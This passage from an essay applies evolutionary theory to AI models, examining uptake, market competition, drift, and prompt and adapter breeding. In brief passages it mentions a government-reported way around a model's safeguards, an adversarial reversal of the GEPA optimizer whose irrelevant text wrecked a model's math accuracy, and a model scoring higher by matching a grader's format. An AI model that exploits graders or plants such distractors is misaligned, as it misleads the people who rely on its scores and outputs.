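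The fitness landscape can also be flat for open-weight models. Most of the base model's children in the Granite family had no children of their own, and a slight improvement to one of them might have gone unnoticed. Its performance would then have changed while its adoption stayed the same. The landscape would be smooth in a sense, but selection would have no difference in adoption to act on.

Adoption probably scores intermediate on C, because some small changes to a product barely affect adoption, while others cross a threshold and affect it sharply. Measuring this properly would require many nearly identical products in the same market, but companies usually change the model, the interface and the price between releases, sometimes all at once.

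The small steps in AI development mostly happen inside training runs, where the loss or a test score determines which way the weights move. Users first encounter a model after a great many of these steps. The smoothness of the loss therefore helps explain how training can build complex abilities, but selection among released models acts on a few large changes.

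## Whether AI systems succeed by their own traits or by distribution and luck

A model can gain more users than a better one because its owner controls a popular website or because a rival's servers fail. S, dependence on intrinsic character, is low when circumstances like these determine which models spread.

Godfrey-Smith defines an intrinsic property as one that does not depend on the existence or arrangement of other things. In *Explaining Drift from a Deterministic Setting*, Bourrat (2016) gives mitochondria as an example of something intrinsic to an organism, and being someone's sibling as an example of something extrinsic. By this definition, limb length is intrinsic but location is not, whether it is an organism standing where lightning strikes or a cell lying where an embryo's germ line forms.

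Bourrat restates the distinction in terms of what would have happened otherwise. Selection is responsible when different individuals in the same circumstances would have had different success, and drift is responsible when the same individuals would have had different success in different circumstances. For AI, if two models would trade market shares after trading owners, prices and places in the app stores, the difference in their market shares was extrinsic.

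### The same weights under two names

Suppose two companies host the same open-weight model. One keeps the model's original name and gets a million users, while the other sells it under an unknown name and gets a thousand. The files are identical, so the weights can't explain the difference in uptake, and S is zero for them in this comparison.

Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which lightning strikes one of two identical twins. Sober's *Fitness and the Twins* considers the thesis that an individual's fitness *supervenes* on its other properties, including the property of living in a certain environment. This means that two individuals can't differ in fitness unless they differ in something else. Identical twins must then be equally fit if their environments are identical, but they may differ in fitness if their environments are only similar. Two hosts never provide identical environments,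 so one copy of a model may well have better prospects than the other, though the host is still the cause of the difference.

One company can also offer the same model through several products. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its Fable 5 model was available through the Claude Platform, Claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. If more people use Fable 5 through one of these than through another, the model's weights don't explain the difference, but a preference for one product's tools or interface might.

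The score therefore depends on whether the unit is the product or the weights. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they used Fable 5, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that this had "real costs for us with customers". The data policy is part of the product but not of the weights. If it drove customers away, they left because of an intrinsic trait of the product, which is an external circumstance for the weights. The same distinction applies when a host's computers run a model slowly.

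### Eight runs of the same music market

Nobody can rerun the AI market to see whether the same products would win again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran this kind of test with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, MusicLab, 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. They rated each song they played from one to five stars and could then download it.

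One group of visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the first group. This measure reflects the visitors' tastes as well as the song's character.

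Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between pairs of worlds. If a song had 2, 4 and 6 percent of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 2, 2 and 4 percentage points, which average 2.7. Some difference would arise by chance even if nobody influenced anyone, so to allow for that they split the independent group in two at random 1,000 times and compared the halves.

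They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Both times, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and it was less predictable. Both effects were stronger with the ranked column.

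Quality still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, and songs of middling quality had the least predictable ranks.

The worlds had the same songs, the same starting counts and comparable visitors. A song's traits therefore can't explain why it did better in one world than in another, so the extra variation between worlds measures how much of success social influence made extrinsic. A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion wasn't self-fulfilling for the market as a whole.

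Hugging Face displays download counts and app stores publish rankings, so people choosing an AI model often see something like the ranked column. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing, product placement and media attention add to it. But a programmer can check whether a model's code runs, which is firmer evidence than a listener's taste. Dissatisfied AI users can also try another product the next day, whereas visitors to MusicLab could take part only once. When users can check a model's results, as in coding, S is probably higher than it is for songs. In casual conversation, where they can't, it is probably closer to the level for songs. We can't estimate the size of either effect from the experiment.

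### Default places, downloads and leaderboards

A model that comes preinstalled on a phone or built into office software reaches people who never compared it with another. Reproduction here means launching instances, so more users mean more copies. Suppose there are four models, two with an ability of 1 and two with an ability of 2. Each attracts a million users per point of ability, and two default places on phones add four million users each.

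| Who gets the default places | Users of the two weaker models (millions) | Users of the two stronger models (millions) | Average ability per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1.67 |
| One weaker and one stronger model | 1 and 5 | 2 and 6 | 1.57 |
| Both stronger models | 1 and 1 | 6 and 6 | 1.86 |
| Both weaker models | 5 and 5 | 2 and 2 | 1.29 |

The average ability of the four models is 1.5. Subtracting this from the last column gives the selection term of the Price equation, which is 0.17 without default places. If one weaker and one stronger model get the default places, the term falls to 0.07, so selection for ability continues at less than half the strength. If both places go to weaker models, the term is negative, even though people who choose for themselves prefer the stronger ones.

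The case in which both stronger models get the places is the most misleading. The selection term is 0.36, more than twice what it was without defaults, but most of it comes from placement. If w is a model's users, z its ability and d the users that a default place brings, then w = z + d, and:

Cov(w, z) = Var(z) + Cov(d, z)

Here Var(z), the variance of ability, is 0.25 and Cov(d, z) is 1, so four-fifths of the covariance reflects which models got the default places. Phone makers may have tested the models and chosen the best, or just installed their own. The selection term is the same in both cases, so a large selection term doesn't establish a high S.

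A shortage of good places can also cause drift. Bourrat describes dandelion seeds of two equally good types blowing over bare rock, with only two patches where a seed can grow. Even with millions of seeds of each type, both patches go to the same type half the time, and the other type disappears. Default positions on the major phones and browsers are about as scarce, so ability can have few chances to make a difference even when there are many capable models.

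Company announcements illustrate how distribution works, though they are not neutral measurements. Anthropic announced that Tata Consultancy Services would provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build products with it for its clients. The consultancy may have compared Claude carefully with its rivals, but most of those employees and clients didn't have to. Anthropic also described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" when it was one of the company's newest models. That figure presumably counts people who had access to the model rather than people who chose it. A new company with an equally good model would have had to gain users gradually.

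When a company retires a model, its customers have to switch, and most of them may choose the company's suggested replacement because their prompts and software already fit its systems. A high retention rate would then be weak evidence that the new model is better than a competitor's.

Download counts for open-weight models reflect both choices and habits. A program that fetches a model every time it starts can add thousands of downloads without anyone making a new decision. A popular tutorial can keep adding downloads of an older model for years after better ones have appeared. If one percent of models received nearly all downloads, the rest might be poor, or people might be following one another, and the counts alone wouldn't show which.

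To separate these explanations, we need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on uptake, like the one the independent group provided for songs. Biologists need a similar measure, because if fitness is just the number of offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition. *Reconceptualising Evolution by Natural Selection* (Bourrat 2015) discusses a solution by Frédéric Bouchard and Alexander Rosenberg, who define an organism as fitter if its traits solve the problems set by its environment more fully. Independent capability tests can provide such a measure for AI models if they test what users need. If usage followed test results closely after allowing for price and placement, S would be high.

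Public leaderboards complicate the comparison because they measure ability and also affect usage. A model that is half a point ahead may get most of the publicity. Godfrey-Smith associates cases like this, where a tiny difference has a large effect, with drift. Bourrat objects that if the tiny difference is intrinsic, the result is still selection, though of a kind that is unlikely to build anything complex. Bourrat seems right. If a model gains a million users because of a real half-point lead, the gain comes from its own traits, so S is high. C is low because a small difference in ability had a large effect.

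The lead may not be real, however. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best result. If random error in the scores has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the ten scores will on average be 7.7 points above the versions' true level. A competitor that enters only one version gets no such bonus. Users who follow the leaderboard would then favor developers that enter more versions.

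### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned on July 1.

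The weights survived throughout, but customers could not run any instances for nineteen days. Whether the cause counts as extrinsic depends on why this happened. As Anthropic understood it, the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that weakness would be a trait of the product. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

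Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying that GPT-5.5 had the same ability as Fable 5. But if that was true, the ability can't explain why Fable 5 disappeared and GPT-5.5 stayed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and objected that it rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. If officials knew of a danger specific to the withdrawn models, they were selecting against an intrinsic trait. Even then, American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell who they were, which had nothing to do with any trait of the weights.

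The models' return also had mixed causes. Cointelegraph's *Anthropic to bring back Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (2026) quotes the company as saying that talks with the government had been productive and that the model came back with new classifiers to block more cybersecurity tasks. The classifiers are part of the product, so the product had changed somewhat when it returned.

The government has since set up a review framework for leading models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, considers it "voluntary" in name only. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration still hadn't published the framework, so it was unclear even which models it covered.

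A secret standard can still select for traits. If reviewers consistently delay models that are good at hacking, models without that ability will spread more easily, whether or not developers know the rule. Secrecy mainly makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether this is happening. S would fall if the decisions depended on something else, such as a company's relations with officials. Transformer raised that possibility about the June order because the government's relationship with Anthropic was already bad.

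Officials couldn't have removed an open-weight model this way, because private copies would have kept running.

### Whether a brand is an inherited trait

Brand and distribution have so far counted as circumstances rather than traits, but one can object that a company passes them on to its new models. Each model receives its predecessor's name and users, along with the money and computers that the predecessor's success brought in. Successors of popular models therefore tend to be popular too. If a trait is anything that makes offspring resemble their parents and affects their success, an established brand appears to be one.

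The objection is right about heredity, but S concerns whether an advantage is intrinsic. Inheritance makes the advantage last without making it intrinsic, as with the possums' hill. Bourrat uses the term *correlated response* for any case where a type spreads because favourable conditions happen to go with it. Such a change is predictable, unlike ordinary drift. We might correctly forecast that a famous company's next model will outsell an unknown company's without learning anything about which model is better.

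Treating the company as the unit makes the objection stronger. Its engineers, data, code and computers are parts of the company, so any success they bring is due to its intrinsic traits. Its reputation and installed base are less clear, because a reputation exists only in other people's minds and an installed base consists of other people. Sterelny's beaver example suggests that a reputation should still count as intrinsic if the company built it and has to maintain it. Moving to the company therefore raises S, but it leaves few offspring for selection to act on, because companies seldom reproduce.

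How much an inherited reputation lowers S for individual models depends on how quickly it follows quality. A simple formula is:

r_new = (1 − k) × r_old + k × q

Here r is the company's reputation, q the quality of its latest model and k the weight that people give to that model. Suppose a company with a reputation of 80 releases two models in a row with a quality of 60. If k is 0.5, its reputation falls to 70 and then to 65. If k is 0.1, it falls only to 78 and then to 76.2, so the second poor model still benefits from the reputation built by much earlier models. When k is low, a newcomer with an excellent model may also run out of money before its reputation catches up.

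The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June was an accidental test of whether users choose models for their ability. Its users could fall back on an older Claude model, move to a competitor or wait. If most chose the older model although a competitor's was better for their work, the brand or the difficulty of switching kept them there. If most moved to the best alternative and stayed until Fable 5 returned, their choices closely tracked ability. Data on those nineteen days would be more informative than ordinary market shares because every user had to choose at the same time.

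Unlike reputation, money can be spent on training. If the profits from one model pay for a larger training run, the next model may be more capable. That ability is in its weights, so it counts as intrinsic, whatever paid for it. This part of the objection should therefore raise the score for AI models. One model's success can also help produce a new design in this way, even if the new model inherits none of the earlier model's weights.

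### Scores for products, open-weight models and internal candidates

For frontier products, S is intermediate across the whole market and low among close rivals. Ability limits success, as quality did for the songs. People would stop using a coding assistant whose code never ran, however heavily it was promoted. But when several products do a job about equally well, being the default or having a familiar name can easily outweigh the remaining differences. S is lower still for the weights inside a product, because the price, tools and data policy are all external to them. The evidence is indirect, and a good comparison of usage with independent test results could raise or lower S.

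One reason to score open-weight models higher is that many hosts can offer the same model, and each host can offer many models. Bourrat points out that when two types in a very large population are spread over the same range of circumstances, every individual in a good location has a counterpart of the other type in an equally good one, so the effects of location cancel out. Similarly, if 50 hosts all offer the same two models, a host's popularity helps both, and differences in uptake depend more on the models themselves. Some of the traits that matter are also plainly intrinsic, such as a model's size, which determines whether it runs on an ordinary laptop.

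This works for a few dozen well-known models, but not for most of the 1.86 million on Hugging Face that Laufer and colleagues analysed. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them, so a fine-tune's downloads may depend more on who made it, or whether a popular account mentioned it, than on its quality. S is therefore intermediate for prominent base models and probably low for the great majority of fine-tunes.

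Candidates that a company compares internally before release come closest to the paradigm. They run on the same computers, answer the same questions and have no brand, price or default placement to help them. If one wins, the main explanation apart from its own traits is random error in the test. Suppose the candidates' true abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each test run adds random error of the same size. Half the variance in their scores is then due to luck. Averaging four runs of each candidate reduces the error variance from 4 to 1, so true ability accounts for 80 percent of the variance in scores.

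Luck can also enter earlier, during training. Two candidates with the same design and data may differ because training started from different random numbers. Bourrat criticises S on the grounds that a burn is intrinsic to an animal, so if lightning burns one animal and it leaves fewer offspring, Godfrey-Smith's distinction would seem to credit the difference to selection. Bourrat therefore requires that an intrinsic property also be invariable, meaning that it doesn't depend on what happens to its bearer under the given conditions. An outage that slows a product for a week is like a burn. A lucky start to training is more like a mutation, because it leaves a lasting difference in the weights that every copy has. A win based on that difference counts towards S when we compare finished weights, but it is luck when we compare training recipes, since the same recipe might do worse next time.

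So the score for internal candidates is high, at least when companies repeat their tests. The winning trait may not be the one the company wanted. In Gan and Isola's experiment, part of the gain on school mathematics came from writing the answer in the form that the grading program accepted. A candidate that wins this way succeeds entirely because of its own traits, but users may find it no better at mathematics.

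## Competition and population size

A model that succeeds by its own traits may still take nothing from its rivals. In that case, reproductive competition (α) is low.

### Why competition marks the paradigm case

Lewontin's conditions don't require scarcity, but Godfrey-Smith treats competition as a mark of the paradigm case, partly because it links individuals into a single population. Without that link, a fast-growing strain of bacteria in one dish and a slow-growing strain in another would also count as a case of selection, though neither affects the other.

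Suppose two AI models start with a million users each, and reproduction means launching an instance for each user. In a year, one model triples its users and the other doubles them. Bertram and Masel (2019) give the change in a type's share of the population, p, over one step:

Δp = (W/W̄ − 1) p

W is the factor by which the type multiplies, and W̄ is the average factor, here 2.5. The faster model's share rises by (3/2.5 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.1, to 60 percent. The slower model's share falls to 40 percent even though its users have doubled. If the market had stayed at two million users and the shares had changed in the same way, the slower model would have lost 200,000 users. Only the fixed market involves competition, and which kind of market it is can't be inferred from the shares alone.

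After ten years at these rates, the slower model would have about 34,000 users in the fixed market and about a billion in the growing one. But in the growing market, the faster model would have to reach 59 billion users by then, far more than there are people, so growth without competition has to end.

The evolutionary biologist James Mallet argues that competition and natural selection are identical, because both depend entirely on differences in growth per head. But his argument concerns populations already limited by crowding. AI models don't yet form such a population, so we can't tell from a difference in growth rates whether any model is losing out.

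In *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, the philosopher John Matthewson argues that competition alone doesn't make organisms a single population. Wading birds and blue crabs, for example, eat the same small fish, so the birds may do worse when the crabs do well. But a crab's descendants can't take over a bird's place in the marsh, so birds and crabs don't form one population. Matthewson therefore adds a requirement of *exchangeability*, a notion he adapts from the geneticist Alan Templeton. Roughly, two individuals are exchangeable if their needs and abilities are so alike that the descendants of one could replace those of the other.

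By this standard, Hugging Face hosts many populations. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from the site between June 2020 and August 2025. Among the most popular models, those that turn text into numbers for searching or sorting accounted for 33 percent of downloads, text generators for 22 percent and image generators for 19 percent. A better image generator can't replace a speech model, even if the two compete for the same chips.

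### What AI systems compete for

Running models compete for *accelerators*, the specialised chips that do their calculations. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

Competition for users is harder to find. Fradkin (2025, *Demand for LLMs*) followed three model releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and a Llama model didn't obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook all the models in its comparison group, but use of those models didn't decline when it arrived. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no obvious effect on its rivals either, though at first it was free and Google limited its use.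 Over the three months around these releases, traffic on OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion *tokens* (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a day.

OpenRouter covers only part of the market and leaves out ChatGPT's own app. If a customer stopped buying directly from one company and came to OpenRouter for another's new model, the switch would look like market growth in OpenRouter's data. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and again finds that new releases differ widely in whether they take users from existing models.

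Surveys of businesses suggest something similar. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11 percent of enterprise teams changed providers in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Even with this smaller share, OpenAI's sales to these customers would have fallen only if the whole market had grown less than 1.85-fold over that period. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that business spending on access to models grew 2.4-fold in the first half of 2025 alone.

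These figures probably understate competition. A new customer who chooses Gemini might otherwise have chosen Claude, and that loss doesn't appear as a drop in Claude's use. To measure α, we'd need to know how many users each model would have had without the other.

Competition is easier to see inside a single firm. The share of firms using more than one model grew from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025, but Demirer and colleagues found that most of these firms gave over 90 percent of their use to one model. Models therefore usually compete for one main place in a firm's software. Engineers also have little time to test alternatives. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that older models often keep their users even on OpenRouter, where switching is easy, and suggests that experiments may be expensive or that developers have built their applications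 around a particular model.

### Retired models and stored files

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took in more text per day than any other model in Fradkin's sample. Anthropic released it in February 2025 and retired it less than a year later, in February 2026, because it wanted the capacity for newer models, not because a rival had displaced it. In spring 2026, Anthropic was recommending Claude Opus 4.6 as the replacement for seven retired models.

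Competition is therefore strongest between a model and its own successors. This raises α, the measure of reproductive competition, but doesn't bring the population much closer to the paradigm case. When a fit bacterium's descendants fill a dish, they crowd out other families. Replacing a company's old model with a new one is more like metamorphosis than reproduction, because the replacement itself doesn't gain the company any ground on other companies.

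A stored model needs only disk space. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models, a commitment it calls "small and low-cost", and anyone can store an open-weight model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists retirement dates for commercial models, but open-weight models have no vendor-set retirement dates. Like a dormant seed, a fine-tune that nobody wanted in 2022 could still become the parent of another model in 2027.

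Whether a model's file survives is thus a poor measure of the model's success, and so is its raw download count. Longpre and colleagues found that old software keeps fetching models from before 2023 without really using them, so they counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, so an open model's lifespan can end while every copy of it is intact.

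Open models compete for developers much more than for storage. A developer who builds a project on Qwen usually doesn't also build it on Llama. Of the 1.88 million models that Longpre and colleagues counted, 851,000 had at least 200 downloads each and together received 97.6 percent of all downloads. This inequality doesn't prove competition, since many of the rest might have attracted nobody even without rivals.

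For frontier models, α is high within a company's own line and low to intermediate between companies while the market grows. For open models, α is close to zero for survival and intermediate for developers' attention, within each kind of use.

### The chance that one new variant takes over

Even strong competition builds little if luck picks the winners, and luck matters more in small populations. Biologists often study this with an idealised population of constant size N, in which each new individual copies a parent picked at random. Suppose one individual has a new variant that raises its expected number of offspring by a fraction s. Motoo Kimura derived the chance that the variant eventually spreads to everyone, and *From Bad to Good* applies his formula to simulated populations:

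P = (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns))

If the variant makes no difference, its chance is 1/N, the same as everyone else's. For a variant that raises or lowers the expected number of offspring by 5 percent, the formula gives:

| Population size | 5% better | No difference | 5% worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.0001 | Practically 0 |

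An improvement is more likely to take over a population of ten than one of 10,000. In the larger population it fails nine times out of ten, because a single copy can easily disappear by chance in its first few generations. But compared with a variant that makes no difference, its chance of taking over is only 1.5 times as high in the population of ten and about 950 times as high in the population of 10,000.

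Harmful variants can also take over small populations. If beneficial and harmful variants arise equally often in the population of ten, 29 percent of those that take over are harmful. Fewer beneficial variants arise in a small population, too. If every individual is equally likely to produce one, the population of 10,000 produces a thousand times as many as the population of ten, and about 630 times as many take over.

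As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs chance when N × s is well above 1. Here it is 0.5 for the population of ten and 500 for the population of 10,000.

### Frontier developers, open models and agents

A simple head count is often the wrong N. The *effective population size*, Nₑ, is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same effect as in the real one. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, work it out for things that people learn from one another. If the population's size is constant, then:

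Nₑ = (N − 1)/σ²

Here σ² is the variance in the number of learners who copy each individual. If everyone copies from R individuals picked at random, Nₑ equals R, however large the population is.

There are few frontier developers. Economists measure concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports, using estimated shares, that this index has fallen from 4,558 to 2,086 for language models, which is equivalent to about five firms of equal size. With five competitors, a 5 percent advantage raises the chance of taking over only from 0.20 to 0.24, so the outcome is still mostly a matter of chance. A 50 percent advantage would raise it to about 0.64, though the formula is only rough for advantages that large. Selection among frontier developers can therefore favour large differences, but it is too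 weak to refine details.

Open models are far more numerous, but a few of them receive much of the attention. Among models created and downloaded between August 2024 and August 2025, the ten most popular each had between 0.8 percent and 2.8 percent (DeepSeek-R1) of downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues. If each download counts as an offspring, the chance that two random offspring have the same parent is at least 0.0022, the sum of the ten squared shares. An idealised population with that chance would have about 460 members, so the effective size of the whole collection is at most about 460. It is smaller still within each kind of use.

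With an Nₑ of 460, a 5 percent advantage gives an Nₑ × s of 23, so selection can still act on it. With a 0.1 percent advantage, the product is 0.46, and chance dominates. This calculation treats popularity as luck. To the extent that people downloaded DeepSeek-R1 because it was good, its large share results from selection, and drift is weaker than an Nₑ of 460 implies.

A large population of agents may have a small effective population size (Nₑ). A million instances of one model have identical weights, so selection among them can't change the weights. It could act on their instructions or memories if agents copied these from one another. If 10,000 agents each copied a randomly chosen agent, Nₑ would be about 10,000. If they all copied from the same ten agents, picked at random, it would be ten, and if they all copied a single coordinator, it would be one.

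Nₑ also depends on the pattern of connections. In Deffner and colleagues' simulations, it fell well below the actual number when a few individuals had most of the connections, and rose above it when most copying was local. A brief collapse in population can also keep Nₑ low for generations. In their example, a population of 1,000 that had shrunk to ten individuals ten generations earlier had an Nₑ of only about 92. An operator who restarted a thousand agents from ten saved copies would cause a similar drop.

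### Where the formula's assumptions fail

The formula assumes a constant population, but use of AI has been growing fast. Growth helps new variants because fewer of them die out early. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* gives a formula by Sarah Otto and Michael Whitlock for a population that grows towards a limit. If the population starts at a tenth of its limit and initially grows by 5 percent per generation, a variant with a 5 percent advantage has about a 0.18 chance of fixation, compared with 0.10 without growth. Their formula requires growth rates below 10 percent, so for AI it indicates only the direction of the effect.

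A variant can also affect population size. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* gives the examples of agriculture and medicine, which changed the number of people. A cheap, capable model can likewise create new uses, as Gemini 2.0 Flash may have done.

Kimura's formula also assumes that the new variant keeps the same advantage and doesn't change while it spreads. Developers keep altering their models, and rivals copy what works, so an advantage may disappear within months. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter typically stayed in the lead for only a few months.

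New AI models also seldom start as a single copy. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives a more general version of the formula that allows for any starting share. In a population of 10,000, a variant with a 5 percent advantage has a chance of about 0.095 of taking over if it starts with one copy, but over 0.9999 if it starts with 100. A company that puts a new model behind an existing product gives it millions of users on the first day, so the model is unlikely to be lost to the early bad luck that eliminates most good mutations. A fine-tune by an unknown developer still faces that risk.

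Finally, the formula gives the chance that one variant replaces all others, which may never happen in AI. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while much less capable models dominated translation and role-play. Because users want different combinations of price and ability for these tasks, several kinds of model can coexist.

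## Prompts, adapters, agent scaffolds and code as units of selection

Two products can run the same model and still behave differently because their prompts, adapters and code differ. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that AI with evolving components may soon emerge from current trends. In a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue against Boudry and Friederich that "copying and modification are cheap" where people share open weights and agent templates. If they are right, prompts, adapters and code may be closer to the paradigm case than whole models are, because people can copy them easily, vary them without a large training run and test them quickly.

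The best evidence comes from programs that breed these units automatically. A unit reproduces when such a program uses it as the starting point for a new unit.

### Breeding prompts

In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) bred prompts in a population of 50 units. Each unit usually held two task prompts, which a language model used in turn to answer a question, and a mutation prompt with instructions for rewriting them. The program paired the units at random, scored them on 100 training questions, and overwrote the loser of each pair with a mutated copy of the winner. Runs typically lasted 20 to 30 generations, producing 500 to 750 new units. Because the mutation prompts changed too, the population could get better at producing useful changes.

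Some new prompts had no parent. The program chose at random among nine ways of making a prompt, one of which asked the model for new hints without showing it any earlier prompt. Another gave the model a correct solution and asked for an instruction that might have produced it. These methods add variation but lower H, the fidelity of heredity. In one setting, the best prompt for school mathematics was the single word "SOLUTION", which scored 83.9 percent. A rival method's best prompt, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, scored 80.2 percent.

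GEPA, a more recent program, relies on diagnosis more than on random rewriting. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe this loop:

1. GEPA sets aside some tasks for choosing parents and scores the starting prompt on each of them.
2. For each of these tasks, it finds the prompts with the highest score. It drops any prompt that another one equals or beats on every task and beats on at least one. Then it picks a parent at random from the rest, with a higher chance for prompts that lead on more tasks.
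3. It runs the parent on a few other tasks and records the model's reasoning, the scores and any comments from the grader, such as error messages.
4. A language model reads this record and rewrites the prompt to correct what went wrong.
5. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the score has improved, the prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the tasks from the first step.
6. The loop repeats until the budget runs out, and GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score.

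Suppose prompt A has the best score on six of ten tasks, B on three and C on one. Under GEPA's rule, A has a 60 percent chance of becoming the next parent, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. A program that always chose the prompt with the best average might build only on A. GEPA's rule kept V from collapsing by protecting specialists such as B and C. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two rules on four sets of tasks with the model Qwen3 8B. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, and always choosing the best prompt raised it by 6.1.

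Evolving prompts can also improve a model's scores more than changing its weights. Across six sets of tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9 with about 3,900 trial runs per set, while reinforcement learning with an adapter reached 48.9 with 24,000. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a gain from 85.2 to 90.8 percent on a set of mathematics problems. Some of that gain came from prompts that specified the required answer format.

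GEPA can also combine two prompts from different branches of the family tree. If a system uses separate prompts for different steps, the child can take the prompt for one step from one parent and the prompt for another step from the other, much as offspring in sexual reproduction inherit genes from both parents. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) reports that merging raised the average for GPT-4.1 Mini by 1.1 points but lowered it for Qwen3 8B by 2.5.

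H is high when the program makes only small edits. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), GEPA was limited to such edits and mostly added warnings about particular mistakes, almost never rewriting the starting prompt. But faithful copying can also preserve clutter. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tracked a prompt that grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195 as lessons from individual tasks accumulated. The resulting prompt transferred badly to new tasks.

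C (continuity) is intermediate for prompts, because a small change to a prompt can sharply change how well it performs. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the goal of the prompt optimizer GEPA, so that it searched for harmless-looking additions that made a model fail. A few irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76 to 10 percent. The model mostly gave a placeholder from its instructions instead of an answer.

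### Luck in small tests

Prompts in a search loop compete on equal terms, so S ought to be high, but a prompt can also win because the test questions happened to suit it. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions at a time and keep the best if it beat the current one. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection.

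The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. When the loop chose prompts using 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the other 600 questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA's apparent gain also exceeded its real gain, by as much as 26 points when it chose prompts using 16 questions.

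Hu and Tang relate this to the *breeder's equation*, which breeders of plants and animals use to predict the result of selection:

R = h² × D

D is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the share of the variation that offspring can inherit. For prompts, h² is the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences between the prompts.

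Suppose the true accuracies of four rewrites have a standard deviation of 4 points. With 16 test questions, an independent test error of 8 points is plausible, so h², the share of variance in scores that comes from true accuracy, is 16/(16 + 64) = 0.2. The best rewrite will then score on average 9.2 points above the mean of the four, but only 1.8 of those points reflect higher true accuracy. With 256 questions, the error falls to about 2 points and h² rises to 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. The best rewrite then scores on average 4.6 points above the mean, of which 3.7 reflect higher true accuracy. A quick test with few questions therefore lowers S, which weakens the claim that small units are more Darwinian because they are quick to test.

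### Adapters and their base model

The usual kind of adapter is a *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in W, whereas a low-rank adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two narrow tables, P and Q:

W_new = W + PQ
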